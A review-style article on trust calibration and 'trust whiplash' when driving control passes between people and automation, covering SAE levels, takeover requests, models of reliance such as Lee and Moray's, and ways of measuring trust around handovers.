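# Trust calibration and trust whiplash when control passes back and forth between people and automation

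## What it means to trust a system that passes control back and forth

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in an automated system and what the system can do. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have written about it since the 1980s. Calibration is harder to achieve and measure when the system does the job only part of the time. For example, a conditionally automated car drives itself along the motorway and returns control to the driver at roadworks, and an AI agent stops partway through a task to ask its user a question, then continues. The person's trust may change each time control passes between them and the system.

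Suppose a driver is on a motorway. The car is steering and keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead while she reads messages on the centre screen. After ten uneventful minutes, she has stopped glancing up. Then the car sounds a tone and displays a message to take the wheel. There are roadworks ahead, and the car is not built to follow temporary lane markings. She looks up, finds the cones and steers through them, now a little less sure of the car. Two kilometres on, an icon shows that automated driving is available again. She touches it, watches the road closely for a minute, and goes back to her messages. If someone had asked her to rate her trust in the car out of 100, she might have said 70 before the tone, 50 among the cones and 65 after the car had been driving again for a while.

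The tone and the message are a takeover request, which signals that the person must take control because the system is reaching a limit. Each change of control, in either direction, is a handover. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) put 31 people through a similar sequence in a driving simulator at Ulm University and collected trust ratings along the way.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

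*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the most widely used definition of trust in this field. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and that person is vulnerable. The definition includes vulnerability because trust is only involved when something the person wants depends on the agent.

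Reliance is what the person does, which in a car means leaving the driving to the automation or taking it back. Lee and See separated trust from reliance using a sequence borrowed from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs about the system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often do not. An operator may trust the automation and still work by hand because switching it on would take more time than the operator has, or more effort than it would save.

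Other researchers define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the act of relying itself. The second definition gives an odd result when a system hands control back. The driver at the roadworks took the wheel because she had to, yet by that definition her trust would have dropped to zero at that moment, whatever she thought of the car.

Reliance can go wrong in two directions, for which Parasuraman and Riley supplied the standard names in 1997. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is relying on it too little. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned; the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of disuse is the paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost some of the benefit. (They also warn that treating reliance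 as on or off is a simplification, since much automation has many modes and people can lean on it by degrees.)

Calibration is how well trust matches capability. The idea goes back to Muir, who in 1987 described ideal trust as exactly reflecting what a system can do and how it actually performs. Lee and See plotted trust against capability. On the diagonal, the two match. Above it is overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and below it is distrust, which can lead to disuse. They paired calibration with resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences in the system's capability from one situation to another. Good calibration does not require high trust, so a driver who has little trust in a poor system is well calibrated.

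Hoff and Bashir (2015) divide trust in automation into three layers by source. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which varies with factors such as age, culture and personality. Situational trust is trust at a particular time and place, and it shifts with the weather, the traffic or the person's confidence that day. Learned trust rests on what the person knows about the particular system. People form initial learned trust from manuals, advertising and hearsay before they first use the system, and dynamic learned trust changes as they gain experience with it.

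*Trust in automated vehicles* (2023), a perspective article by researchers at BMW and several European universities, accepts most of this but finds the line between situational and learned trust too blurred. Dynamic learned trust grows out of particular situations, and researchers have used the two terms interchangeably. The article proposes a simpler split between expectations, which people bring to the system, and calibration, which continues for as long as they meet new situations. The objection is a strong one for handovers. When the driver's rating falls to 50 among the cones, we can't tell from the number whether she thinks the car is bad at roadworks or less capable overall than she had supposed.

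### Who has the task, and who decides when it moves

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) distinguished shared control from traded control in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which is about remotely operated undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Car researchers still use the distinction. In shared control, the person and the computer work on the same task at the same time, as when a steering system adds a guiding force while the driver turns the wheel. In traded control, they work on it at different times, as with the car on the motorway, which either steers itself or leaves the steering to the driver.

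*Human factors of transitions in automated driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) explains the same idea with switches. Steering and speed each have one switch for the driver and one for the automation. If only one switch is on, that party does the task alone, and if both are on, they share it. The driver and the automation can therefore trade control of speed and share control of steering on the same journey.

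Either the system or the operator can decide when to trade control. The system decides in adaptive automation, and the operator decides in adaptable automation. Real designs mix the two. In the simulator that Kraus et al. used, the software issued takeover requests, but participants could also switch the automation on and off with a touch display and take back control whenever they liked.

Lu and colleagues classify handovers more finely, by whether the change is required, who starts it and who has control afterwards. The first distinction is the most useful for studying trust. A driver who takes the wheel when she doesn't have to, or leaves the automation off when it is available, may well distrust it. Researchers can infer very little about trust from her response to a takeover request, because she has no choice.

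### The SAE levels, and systems in use in 2026

The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0, none, to Level 5, automated driving wherever a human could drive. The newest edition of the scale, SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), gives short descriptors for each level, with the caution that they do not replace the full definitions:

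- At Level 2 the system supports the driver with both steering and speed, and the driver must supervise it continually.
- At Level 3, or conditional automation, the system drives under defined conditions, and a human must drive after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction.
- At Level 4 the system drives under defined conditions, and no human has to take over to keep the risk down.

The notice at Level 3 can be short. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE updates its levels of driving automation*, an account of the previous edition, describes a gap of at least a few seconds between the request and when the person must drive.

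Two features of the scale matter for trust. First, a level applies to whichever feature is running at the moment, so one car can be at Level 3 on one stretch of road and at Level 0 on the next. Second, a level describes the role the person is supposed to have. Someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the car in front, is still the driver in SAE's terms, but is neglecting that role. Lu and colleagues built their scheme to describe what people and automation are actually doing, so it distinguishes drivers who watch the road from those who don't, even in identical cars. A study of reliance therefore needs to record where people looked as well as the level of the system.

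Level 3 cars are the clearest current example of traded control, but they are rare. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), the systems BMW and Mercedes-Benz had on the market in April were available only in very limited numbers. BMW was discontinuing its system in that year's facelift of the 7 Series, and S&P Global expected Mercedes-Benz to drop its own from the S-Class and EQS. The reasons included cost, narrow conditions of use, weak demand and the manufacturer's liability while the car drives itself. Regulators are still interested in the technology. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reported in September that China had published the final text of its first mandatory safety standard for Levels 3 and 4. The scarcity of Level 3 cars is probably one reason why so much of the evidence on repeated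 handovers comes from simulators.

Hands-free Level 2 systems, which the industry calls Level 2+, are spreading faster. Control of steering and speed also passes back and forth between these systems and the driver, who remains liable and must keep watching the road.

Driverless Level 4 fleets form a third group, because they rely on people at a distance. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme, published guidance in August on training these remote assistants, and AVSC (2026) describes remote assistance as an important operational function for such vehicles. A remote assistant gives information or advice to a vehicle that cannot handle a situation, whereas a remote driver takes over the braking, steering and acceleration. Control of the driving task therefore changes hands only in remote driving, since remote assistance passes a decision to a person while the car keeps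 driving.

### System limits and malfunctions

The roadworks in the example are a system limit, a condition that the designers did not build the system for and that it can detect in time to issue a request. A malfunction is an error within the conditions the system was built for, and it comes without a planned handover. If the car had suddenly drifted out of its lane on a clear motorway, that would have been a malfunction. (SAE's "evident vehicle malfunction" is something else. SAE treats the vehicle's other parts separately from the driving automation, so a burst tyre would be closer to what it has in mind.)

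The two events ought to affect trust differently. A malfunction on the open motorway gives the driver reason to trust the car less there. A timely request at a real limit does not, because the system is working as intended and the request teaches her where one boundary lies. People may not react this way, however. Kraus et al. predicted that trust would fall after both, reasoning that people expect automation to be nearly flawless and that any limit falls short of that expectation.

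The distinction between a limit and a malfunction is less clear than the definitions suggest. Kraus et al. list hazardous weather among the causes of malfunction, but by their own definition, heavy rain that the designers had excluded would count as a limit. A system may also fail to detect that it has met conditions it was not built for. The driver then gets no request to take over, and the event looks to her just like a malfunction. She can observe whether a warning came and how much time it gave her, so a study that reports only "a failure" leaves out what participants experienced.

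### Why alternating control is a special case

Each handover interrupts the driver, who has to drop what she was doing, work out what is around her and steer. It also gives her evidence about the system. If she then gives the car a lower trust rating, that may reflect the strain of the interruption or a considered judgement of the car, and the rating alone does not show which.

The driver's evidence about the car is also lopsided. Lu and colleagues give the driver's monitoring a value, alpha, from 0 (asleep at the wheel, for instance) to 1 (fully aware of the scene). In the example, alpha climbs from near 0 towards 1 within seconds, and when the driver looks up she sees the one place on her route where the car cannot cope. She missed most of the good driving before it. From the quiet stretches she learned chiefly that nothing had happened, which is weaker evidence than watching the car deal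 with a lorry cutting in. For this reason, *Trust in automated vehicles* treats side tasks as a possible barrier to calibration, although Level 3 automation exists largely to permit them.

While the driver steers through the cones, she is not depending on the automation, so by Lee and See's definition she has nothing to trust it with at that moment. A trust rating she gives then is best read as a forecast about the next automated stretch. Kraus et al. collected ratings during both manual and automated driving, and the two kinds may not be strictly comparable.

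By the second request to take over, a driver has already learned from the first what a request means, so a series of handovers is not a series of separate tests of trust. *Trust in automated vehicles* argues that researchers should measure experience by the number of distinct situations a driver has met rather than by hours or kilometres. By that measure, ten requests at similar roadworks are closer to one experience than to ten.

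### "Trust whiplash"

"Trust whiplash" is an informal label for a sharp rise and fall of trust over a few handovers. It has no agreed definition or scale. Researchers call moment-to-moment change in trust "trust dynamics". For example, in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people rated their trust in an automated decision aid after each of 40 trials of a memory task. The aid only gave recommendations and never had control, so the research term also covers changes in trust that happen without handovers.

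The working definition here uses two numbers. The drop is the rating before a handover minus the lowest rating after it, and the share recovered is the fraction of that drop regained by a later time chosen in advance. The motorway driver's rating fell from 70 to 50 and then rose to 65, so she regained 15 of the 20 points lost, or 75 per cent. If trust never fell, the share is undefined. Both numbers also depend on when the ratings are taken. Without the rating among the cones, her ratings would be 70 and 65, and the drop would appear to be 5 points.

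A large drop in trust may be justified. Suppose that a rating of 70 was about right for the open motorway. If she was rating how the car would handle roadworks, the drop to 50 brought her closer to the truth, though perhaps not close enough. If she was still rating the open motorway, where the car had done nothing wrong, the drop took her further from it. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs to know what the car could do at each point on the route, which the driver's ratings don't show.

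## Deciding how much trust a system deserves

A trust rating of 70 out of 100 can be too high for one car and too low for another. To judge whether it is either, a researcher needs to compare it with a measure, in the same unit, of what the car can do under stated conditions.

In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) found no single definition of appropriate trust, and noted that researchers often confuse it with appropriate reliance. In an early study, Bauhs and Cooke (1994) defined calibration as the relation between how much people used a system and how reliable it was, which leaves out the person's attitude. Their results suggest that attitude and use need separate measures. Information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice.

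The simplest standard is a success rate, such as how many roadworks out of 100 the car gets through unaided. If the driver estimates the same number, a researcher can subtract one from the other. Most trust ratings do not allow this. The scale in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, for example, ran from no trust at all to complete trust, and a rating of 70 on such a scale does not necessarily mean that the person expects 70 successes in 100. Researchers can use it to tell whether trust rose or fell, but not whether it ended up too high.

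*Trust in automated vehicles* argues that a judgement of the balance between trust and capability explains more about how and when people use automation than an objective measurement would. In one of its examples, a person distrusts a car that drives safely and obeys the law. Judgement is enough to recognise this as poor calibration, but it is much less help with a driver who expects the car to cope 85 per cent of the time when the true figure is 92.

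No single reliability threshold suits every operator. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* kept its decision aid at least 70 per cent reliable because an earlier meta-analysis had found that automation tends to help above roughly that level and may do harm below it. That rule is reasonable for designing an experiment, but whether automation helps a particular operator depends on how well that person does the job without it. A controller that succeeds 70 per cent of the time improves on an operator who succeeds 60 per cent of the time, but not on one who succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

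### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See add a third property, specificity, to calibration and resolution. Resolution and specificity describe how trust that is well calibrated on average can still be wrong in particular cases.

Trust has poor resolution when large differences in a system's capability correspond to only small differences in trust. Suppose a car can handle 98 per cent of clear motorway and 70 per cent of roadworks, but its driver estimates 93 and 88. She knows the car is better on clear motorway, but she thinks the gap is 5 points when it is 28. If four-fifths of her route is clear motorway and the rest is roadworks, her average estimate is 92 and the car's true average is 92.4, so a study that compared only the averages would report excellent calibration.

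Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular time. With high functional specificity, a driver can trust the car's speed control and doubt its steering. With high temporal specificity, her trust follows the car's capability from moment to moment, including when the surroundings change what it can do. With low temporal specificity, her trust lags behind. When she leaves the roadworks, the car is back on the kind of road it handles best, but her trust is still at the level that was right for the roadworks. Lee and See expect such a lag to make both trust and reliance unstable.

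Resolution and specificity overlap when capability changes with the situation, as it does at roadworks. A driver who trusts the car equally everywhere fails on both. They differ when her trust varies widely between situations in which the car is equally capable, for instance if she trusts it far less at night even though darkness doesn't affect it.

People can judge how much to trust each part of a system separately. In the plant experiments described below, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. Training can also make trust more appropriate. Lee and See cite a study by Masalonis in which it did so for air traffic controllers using decision aids whose reliability varied with the situation.

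### Trust weighed against confidence in one's own skill

In an experiment published in 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray asked people to run a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which could be put under automatic or manual control. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* describes the experiment, in which each participant completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after every trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump stopped responding accurately. Trust rose slowly while the pump was reliable and fell steeply after each fault.

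*Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998), a US Air Force report that Lee and Moray both reviewed, states that the faults made the pump's output differ from the operator's setting by 15 to 35 per cent on average. Each time step was six minutes, which is slow compared with a takeover on a motorway.

Trust alone did not explain what operators did, so the later experiments also measured their confidence in controlling the plant by hand. Operators with high self-confidence and low trust tended to use manual control, while those with low self-confidence and high trust tended to use the automatic controllers. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports that a statistical model based on trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias explained 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variance in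 use of the three controllers. A further experiment with different faults replicated the result.

Researchers often shorten this finding to a rule: people use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. The equation from Lee and Moray's 1994 paper, which Raeth and Reising reprint, is looser than that. With the symbols simplified, it is

A(t) = p × A(t − 1) + q × [T(t) − S(t)] + r × B + e(t)

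Here A(t) is the share of the work that the operator gives to the automation at time t, T is trust, S is self-confidence, B is the operator's general bias for or against automation, and e is random variation. The weights p, q and r set how much each part counts. Use depends on the gap between trust and self-confidence, but also on habit and bias, so an operator who dislikes automation may keep working by hand even when trust exceeds self-confidence. Because previous use is one of the predictors, trust and self-confidence cannot account for all the variance explained.

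Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, came close to testing the bare rule. They simulated operators whose preference for automation was trust minus self-confidence, and who switched modes only when that preference passed a threshold. They compared the simulation with data from a later plant study, in which 24 people completed 38 four-minute trials with faults in either the automatic or the manual controls. The real operators mostly spent a whole trial in one mode. With a moderate threshold, the model accounted for 79 per cent of the variance in one of the four experimental conditions. With the threshold at zero, which is the bare rule, the simulated operators kept switching back and forth, and the figure fell to 6 per cent. Gao and Lee tuned the model to the same data, so 79 per cent overstates its accuracy, but the drop at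 zero is hard to explain by tuning alone. People seem to switch only when the other mode has a clear advantage.

Studies differ on whether people's trust in automation affects how much they use it. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, gave 17 US military aviators four trials of a simulated multitasking job, with automation that was either 70 or 90 per cent reliable. Neither the aviators' general tendency to trust automation nor their trust after each trial predicted how much they used it. They were more likely to delegate tracking and resource management than other tasks. When their workload was high, they were also more likely to accept a prompt to switch the automation on. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reviews the small body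 of earlier work on people who can switch automation on and off. She finds that trust and self-confidence together influence the choice, while accuracy and task difficulty do not.

The two results don't directly contradict each other, since the aviation study measured trust without self-confidence, and 17 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. In *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated a related plant experiment with undergraduates and failed to reproduce its account of how trust develops, in which faith in the machine comes first. They did not test the self-confidence rule, but their result is a reason not to rely heavily on any one plant study. The rule is a fair first approximation for unhurried choices, which in a car means switching the automation on and taking back control without being asked.

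Even where the rule holds, good reliance requires more than well-calibrated trust. Lee and See describe an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A route consists of equal segments, 80 per cent ordinary road and 20 per cent roadworks. The driver knows her own success rates and uses the automation whenever she trusts it more than herself. She knows the automation's average success rate, 92.4 per cent, and expects that rate on both kinds of road.

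| | Ordinary road | Roadworks | Whole route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of segments | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Automation succeeds | 98% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Driver succeeds | 95% | 90% | 94% |
| Best choice | Automation, 98% | Driver, 90% | 96.4% |
| Choice when trust is 92.4% everywhere | Driver, 95% | Automation, 70% | 90% |

Her trust is exactly right on average, but she makes the wrong choice on every segment. On ordinary road she compares the car's average success rate of 92.4 per cent with her own 95 and drives herself. At roadworks she compares the same average with her own 90 and lets the car drive. She fails on 10 per cent of segments, compared with 3.6 per cent under the best allocation. She would do better driving the whole way, or even leaving the automation on throughout.

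Suppose the driver now learns from experience. She uses the automation only at roadworks, so she sees it only where it fails three times in ten. If her single estimate of its reliability drops below 90 per cent, she stops using it and her success rate rises to 94 per cent. Her results have improved even though her trust has moved away from the system's true average. Her trust may also stay low. Lee and See point out that people cannot observe automation that carries out actions unless they are using it, and suggest this as one reason why trust fails to recover fully when reliability improves. Because this driver no longer uses the automation, she will not find out that it outperforms her on ordinary road.

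Knowing whether the car is better than the driver in a given situation matters more than knowing exactly how good it is. A driver who expected the car to score 96 per cent on ordinary road and 85 at roadworks would overrate it by 15 points at roadworks and still choose correctly everywhere. She could more easily lose the small benefit of using the car on ordinary road, where it is only 3 points better than she is. If she needed a gap of 5 points before switching, as Gao and Lee's threshold suggests people might, she would take the wheel at the first roadworks and never give it back. She would then score 94 per cent on the rest of the route, even if she knew the car's abilities perfectly.

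On a road, some failures are more serious than others and handovers carry their own risk, but the example ignores both. If a failure among the cones is more likely to hurt someone, the case for driving there by hand is stronger than it looks from the percentages. But the risk of two handovers may outweigh a gain of 3 points.

### What a justified takeover request should do to trust

The table also leaves out warnings. It counts every roadworks segment that the automation cannot manage as a failure, although a conditionally automated car is supposed to hand those segments to the driver. Suppose it always did so in time, and that she then succeeded at her usual 90 per cent. Leaving the automation on at roadworks would succeed 97 per cent of the time: 70 from the car, and 27 from the driver on the 30 it passed to her. That beats her own 90, so the right choice at roadworks reverses. The break-even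 point is a car that gives timely warning in about 74 per cent of the cases it cannot handle. (This is generous to the driver, who may do worse after looking up from a message than she would have done by driving all along.)

How much the driver should rely on the car therefore depends on how likely it is to handle an event and, when it cannot, how likely it is to warn her in time. She can estimate these two chances separately, and the same event can raise one estimate and lower the other.

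| What happens at the roadworks | Estimate that the car copes | Estimate that it warns when it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| It gets through unaided | Should rise | No new evidence |
| It makes a timely request at a real limit | Should fall | Should rise |
| It fails without a request | Should fall | Should fall |

Suppose, using invented numbers for the middle row, that she expects the car to cope with 80 per cent of roadworks and to warn her in half of the remaining cases. She then expects an unannounced failure at 10 roadworks in 100. After a timely request, she lowers her coping estimate to 75 per cent and raises her warning estimate to 70 per cent, so she expects unannounced failures at 7.5 in 100. She now thinks the car is less able but also less likely to fail without warning. If asked for one trust score, she could honestly give a lower or a higher number, depending on which of the two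 she thought the question was about.

The two estimates should also guide different behaviour. The driver can use her coping estimate to predict how often the car will interrupt her, but she should base the decision to look away from the road on the risk of an unannounced failure. A driver who complains more about the car and watches it less after several good requests is therefore not necessarily confused.

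How far she should move each estimate depends on what she already knew, and Bayesian updating formalises this. If she had read in the manual that the car always hands over at roadworks, the request would give her no reason to lower her coping estimate. She also seldom sees proof that a request was justified, because she takes the wheel before the car can fail. Visible cones are decent evidence that it was. A request on an apparently empty road is harder to interpret, and if the car could have coped, she learns nothing from the request about how the car behaves when it can't.

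This division into two estimates is argued from the definitions rather than shown by experiment, but several findings suggest that people can make distinctions of this sort. The closest published parallel is Meyer's (2001) distinction, cited by Lee and See, between automation that indicates when all is well, so that the operator acts when the indication is missing, and automation that signals when something is wrong. Meyer found that people were more cautious with the second type. A conditionally automated car does both, since its silence implies that all is well and its takeover request is an alarm. In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, people used separate trust scales to rate a plant's performance and the process behind it. Their ratings of performance varied with how well the plant was running, whereas their ratings of the process were most affected by whether there was a fault.

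Faults also damage trust less when they are predictable. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results hurt trust more than a large constant one, and that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. A well-timed request to take over makes the automation's limits more predictable. *Trust in automated vehicles* suggests something similar in its example of good calibration, a driver who gets ready to take over because she expects a request.

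Other evidence suggests that people's overall trust depends on how well they think the system copes, and mostly ignores whether it warns them. Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) found that operators based their trust ratings mainly on how competent they thought the automation was, and Lee and See conclude from the same work that a system's worst behaviour tends to set the level of trust. Mishler found that a takeover request lowers trust as much as a failure does. These findings suggest that a designer should not count on a takeover request to preserve drivers' trust. However, they describe how people behave, and do not show that a justified request ought to lower overall trust.

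One explanation is the "perfect automation schema", the expectation that machines do not err. People who hold it don't expect a good machine to have limits, so the first limit they see counts heavily against the system. Lee and See, citing 2002 work by Dzindolet and colleagues, describe how people who initially expect perfect performance may abandon automation once they find it imperfect. Kraus et al. based their prediction about takeover requests on much the same idea.

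The schema would explain a drop in trust but not justify it, and its prediction depends on what the driver expected the car to do perfectly. A request to take over at roadworks breaks her expectation if she thought the car could drive everywhere, but confirms it if she expected the car always to warn her before handing back control.

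## Choosing how to measure trust around a handover

In most handover studies, drivers give one overall trust score. This score does not separate a driver's trust in the car to cope with roadworks from her trust in it to warn her reliably, but a driver who has just taken the wheel has little time for longer questions. Researchers therefore also record what she does, where she looks, and physical signs such as her heart rate, though these all measure trust only indirectly.

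| Measure | What it records | How often | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full questionnaire | Agreement with 9 to 25 statements | Before and after a drive, or at a planned stop | Changes between those points |
| Single rating | One number for overall trust | After each event, or every half-minute or so | What the person was judging |
| Share of time on automation | Use of the system while it is available | Continuously | Habit and self-confidence |
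| Unprompted takeovers | Times the person takes control without a request | Whenever they happen | The reason |
| Reaction time to a request | Delay before the first control input | Once per request | What the person would have chosen to do |
| Side-task work | Output on another task during automation | Continuously | Practice and effort |
| Gaze | Where the person looks | Many times a second | Why they look there |
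| Heart rate and skin conductance | Bodily arousal | About once a second or more | Whether trust is the cause |

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of research on takeovers, compares self-reports, side tasks, behaviour and physiology on five criteria: timeliness, robustness, ease of implementation, intrusiveness and validity. It recommends combining several kinds of measure. Combining them helps only if their weaknesses differ. For example, reaction time and side-task output both depend on how hard a participant tries, so agreement between them is weak evidence about trust.

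### Questionnaires

The most widely used trust questionnaire is the one that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It grew out of word studies described in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998). Seven graduate students of linguistics or English judged which words had to do with trust, and another 120 people then rated how closely 96 words were related to trust or distrust. In a further study, participants compared words in pairs. The team then sorted the words into 12 clusters and wrote a statement for each.

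People rate each statement from 1, "not at all", to 7, "extremely". *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) gives "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive" as examples. In two online studies of 270 people each, it found a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94. Alpha measures how closely the answers to different items correlate, and its maximum is 1. Participants read descriptions of AI systems, including a self-driving car, and gave higher scores to those described as performing well or acting with integrity. The scale can therefore detect large differences between systems in written descriptions, but a high alpha does not show whether it can detect a small change after one takeover request.

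Researchers disagree about whether the scale measures one thing or two. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposites because ratings of the two had a correlation of about −0.95, but those were ratings of words. "Loyalty" and "betray" may be near-opposites in meaning, but a driver can trust a car on the open motorway and distrust it at roadworks.

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the scale on 1,485 people, who watched videos of a chatbot and an automated vehicle, one behaving well and the other badly. Trust and distrust had a correlation of −0.70, and a model with two factors fitted the answers better than a model with one. The two-factor model still missed the team's target of below 0.06 on one measure of misfit, with a value of 0.103 compared with 0.157 for the one-factor model. Alpha was 0.94 for the seven trust items and 0.88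 for the five distrust items.

Scharowski and colleagues recommend scoring trust and distrust separately. They concede that the distrust factor may only reflect how people respond to negatively worded statements, an explanation that *Trust in automated vehicles* favours. Reporting both scores is safest, because readers who think trust is a single thing can still combine them, but readers who want separate scores can't recover them from a published average.

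The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), an expert review in an online catalogue of questionnaires, also criticizes the scale because its developers tested words but published statements, without reporting how they turned the words into statements. In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues tested whether the scale itself could bias people's answers. If the scale does have a constant upward bias, it would cancel out in a comparison of trust before and after a handover, but it would weaken a claim that drivers trust a system too much.

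Madsen and Gregor's Human-Computer Trust scale, also from 2000, divides trust into perceived reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment. Its 25 statements include whether the system performs reliably and whether the user would feel a sense of loss without it. The scale showed high reliability in the developers' own sample, and researchers have since used it in air traffic control simulations. Madsen and Gregor wrote the statements for software that gives advice, so a researcher would have to reword several of them for a car. Scharowski and colleagues warn that the scale should be checked again after even small changes in wording.

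The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) has nine statements, such as "The system can be trusted to do its job". *From Overtrust to Distrust* (2025), the simulator study described below, reports an alpha of 0.89 from the original validation. TOAST's developers objected to the Jian scale's distrust items because those items imply that a machine might have intentions or deceive people.

The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) lists the 19 statements in Moritz Körber's questionnaire. A handover could well change how much people agree with "The system reacts unpredictably", but averaging all 19 answers would dilute any such change because the average includes statements like "I already know similar systems", where agreement should stay the same.

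### Why repeated testing needs short forms

At five seconds a statement, the Jian scale takes a minute to complete, and a car at 100 km/h travels 1.7 kilometres in that time. The driver at the roadworks would nearly have reached the point where automated driving becomes available again. Answering the questions would also interrupt the experience being measured. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* notes that researchers typically give the full scale only at the end of a task or block.

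The same paper introduces a three-item version, the Short Trust in Automation Scale. In two further studies, the short scale predicted people's intentions to rely on an AI system much as the full scale did. Three items are still a lot to answer while steering through cones, but a driver can manage them once the car is driving again.

Many researchers use a single rating instead. *Trust in automated vehicles* advises doing so only when there is no alternative, and following up with further studies. Alpha is undefined for one item, so researchers can't use it to judge how much of a 10-point fall is noise. They can estimate the noise by collecting several ratings over a period when nothing happens to change the driver's trust.

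The timing of the question matters as much as its length. In *TRUCE-AV* (2025), a dataset from a driving simulator, participants rated their trust from 1 to 10 after a driving event or a neutral stretch, ten times in the first drive and seven in the second. They also completed a longer questionnaire before and after the study. Other researchers prompt people at fixed intervals, which is easier to automate, but a prompt every 25 seconds may arrive 2 seconds after one takeover request and 20 seconds after the next. Ratings tied to events are better for scoring drops and recoveries in trust, with some ratings from neutral stretches for comparison.

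### What drivers do

The share of time on automation is the time a driver uses the system divided by the time it is available. If automated driving is available for 24 minutes of a 40-minute trip and the driver uses it for 18, her share is 75 per cent. Dividing by the whole trip would give 45 per cent and make her seem much warier than she is. In the pasteurisation plant experiments, use depended on habit and self-confidence as well as trust, so someone who leaves the automation off after a handover has not necessarily lost trust in it.

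A driver may take over unprompted because they distrust the automation or because they want to leave at the next exit. Unprompted takeovers can also be rare, so a 15-minute simulator drive without one doesn't show that the driver trusts the car completely. It helps to record the traffic and road at each takeover and to ask the driver about it afterwards.

Reaction time to a takeover request is easy to record but hard to interpret. A driver who trusts the car may react slowly because she has stopped watching the road. The earlier research reviewed in *From Overtrust to Distrust* is mixed. Helldin and colleagues found that displays showing the system's uncertainty lowered trust and made takeovers faster, while Manchon and colleagues found no reliable effect of initial trust.

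*From Overtrust to Distrust* measured reaction time, work on a side task, and trust as reported on the TOAST questionnaire. Its 26 drivers, all students, faced four takeover requests in a fixed order, prompted by a disabled vehicle, roadworks, a motorway exit and a pedestrian crossing illegally. While the car drove, they searched for and touched target circles on a tablet. They completed TOAST after a practice session and again after each request, with a short break before the next scenario.

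Trust rose and then levelled off. Drivers who started below the median gained 1.37 points on the seven-point scale by the third request, and those who started above it gained 0.69. Trust had a correlation of 0.43 with correct touches per second. Reaction time did not change significantly across the four requests.

The link between trust and side-task work is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001, but a correlation of 0.43 among 26 separate people would give about 0.03, so the analysis probably counted each driver's four exposures as independent observations. Trust and touching speed both rose during the session, so practice could have produced some of the correlation. The researchers also told participants to do their best on the side task, which would encourage even a wary driver to keep touching circles.

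The reaction-time result does not rule out a real slowdown. The 90 per cent confidence interval for the change from the first request to the fourth runs from 0.213 seconds faster to 0.466 seconds slower. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 13 metres in 0.466 seconds. Participants were told to resume control as quickly as possible, so the times may reflect how fast they could react more than how ready they would be on an ordinary commute.

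Walker et al. (2024) support side-task engagement as a possible indirect measure of trust, and argue that researchers should always pair questionnaires with a more dynamic measure. Side-task engagement is most convincing as a measure when people choose how much of the task to do.

### Where drivers look

People who trust automation should need to watch it less. In 2016 Hergeth and colleagues found that drivers who reported more trust monitored the automated driving less often. Eye trackers can record where drivers look without interrupting them, but gaze also depends on whether the person or the automation is driving. In an experiment by Pipkorn and colleagues, drivers directed 75.4 per cent of their gaze at the road when driving by hand and 41.2 per cent during automated driving. A study that uses gaze to measure trust should therefore compare automated stretches with each other.

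Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, tracked the eyes of 34 drivers in a Level 3 simulator. Drivers who reported higher trust looked at a tablet for longer during automated driving and around handovers. Trust was not significantly linked to looking at the road.

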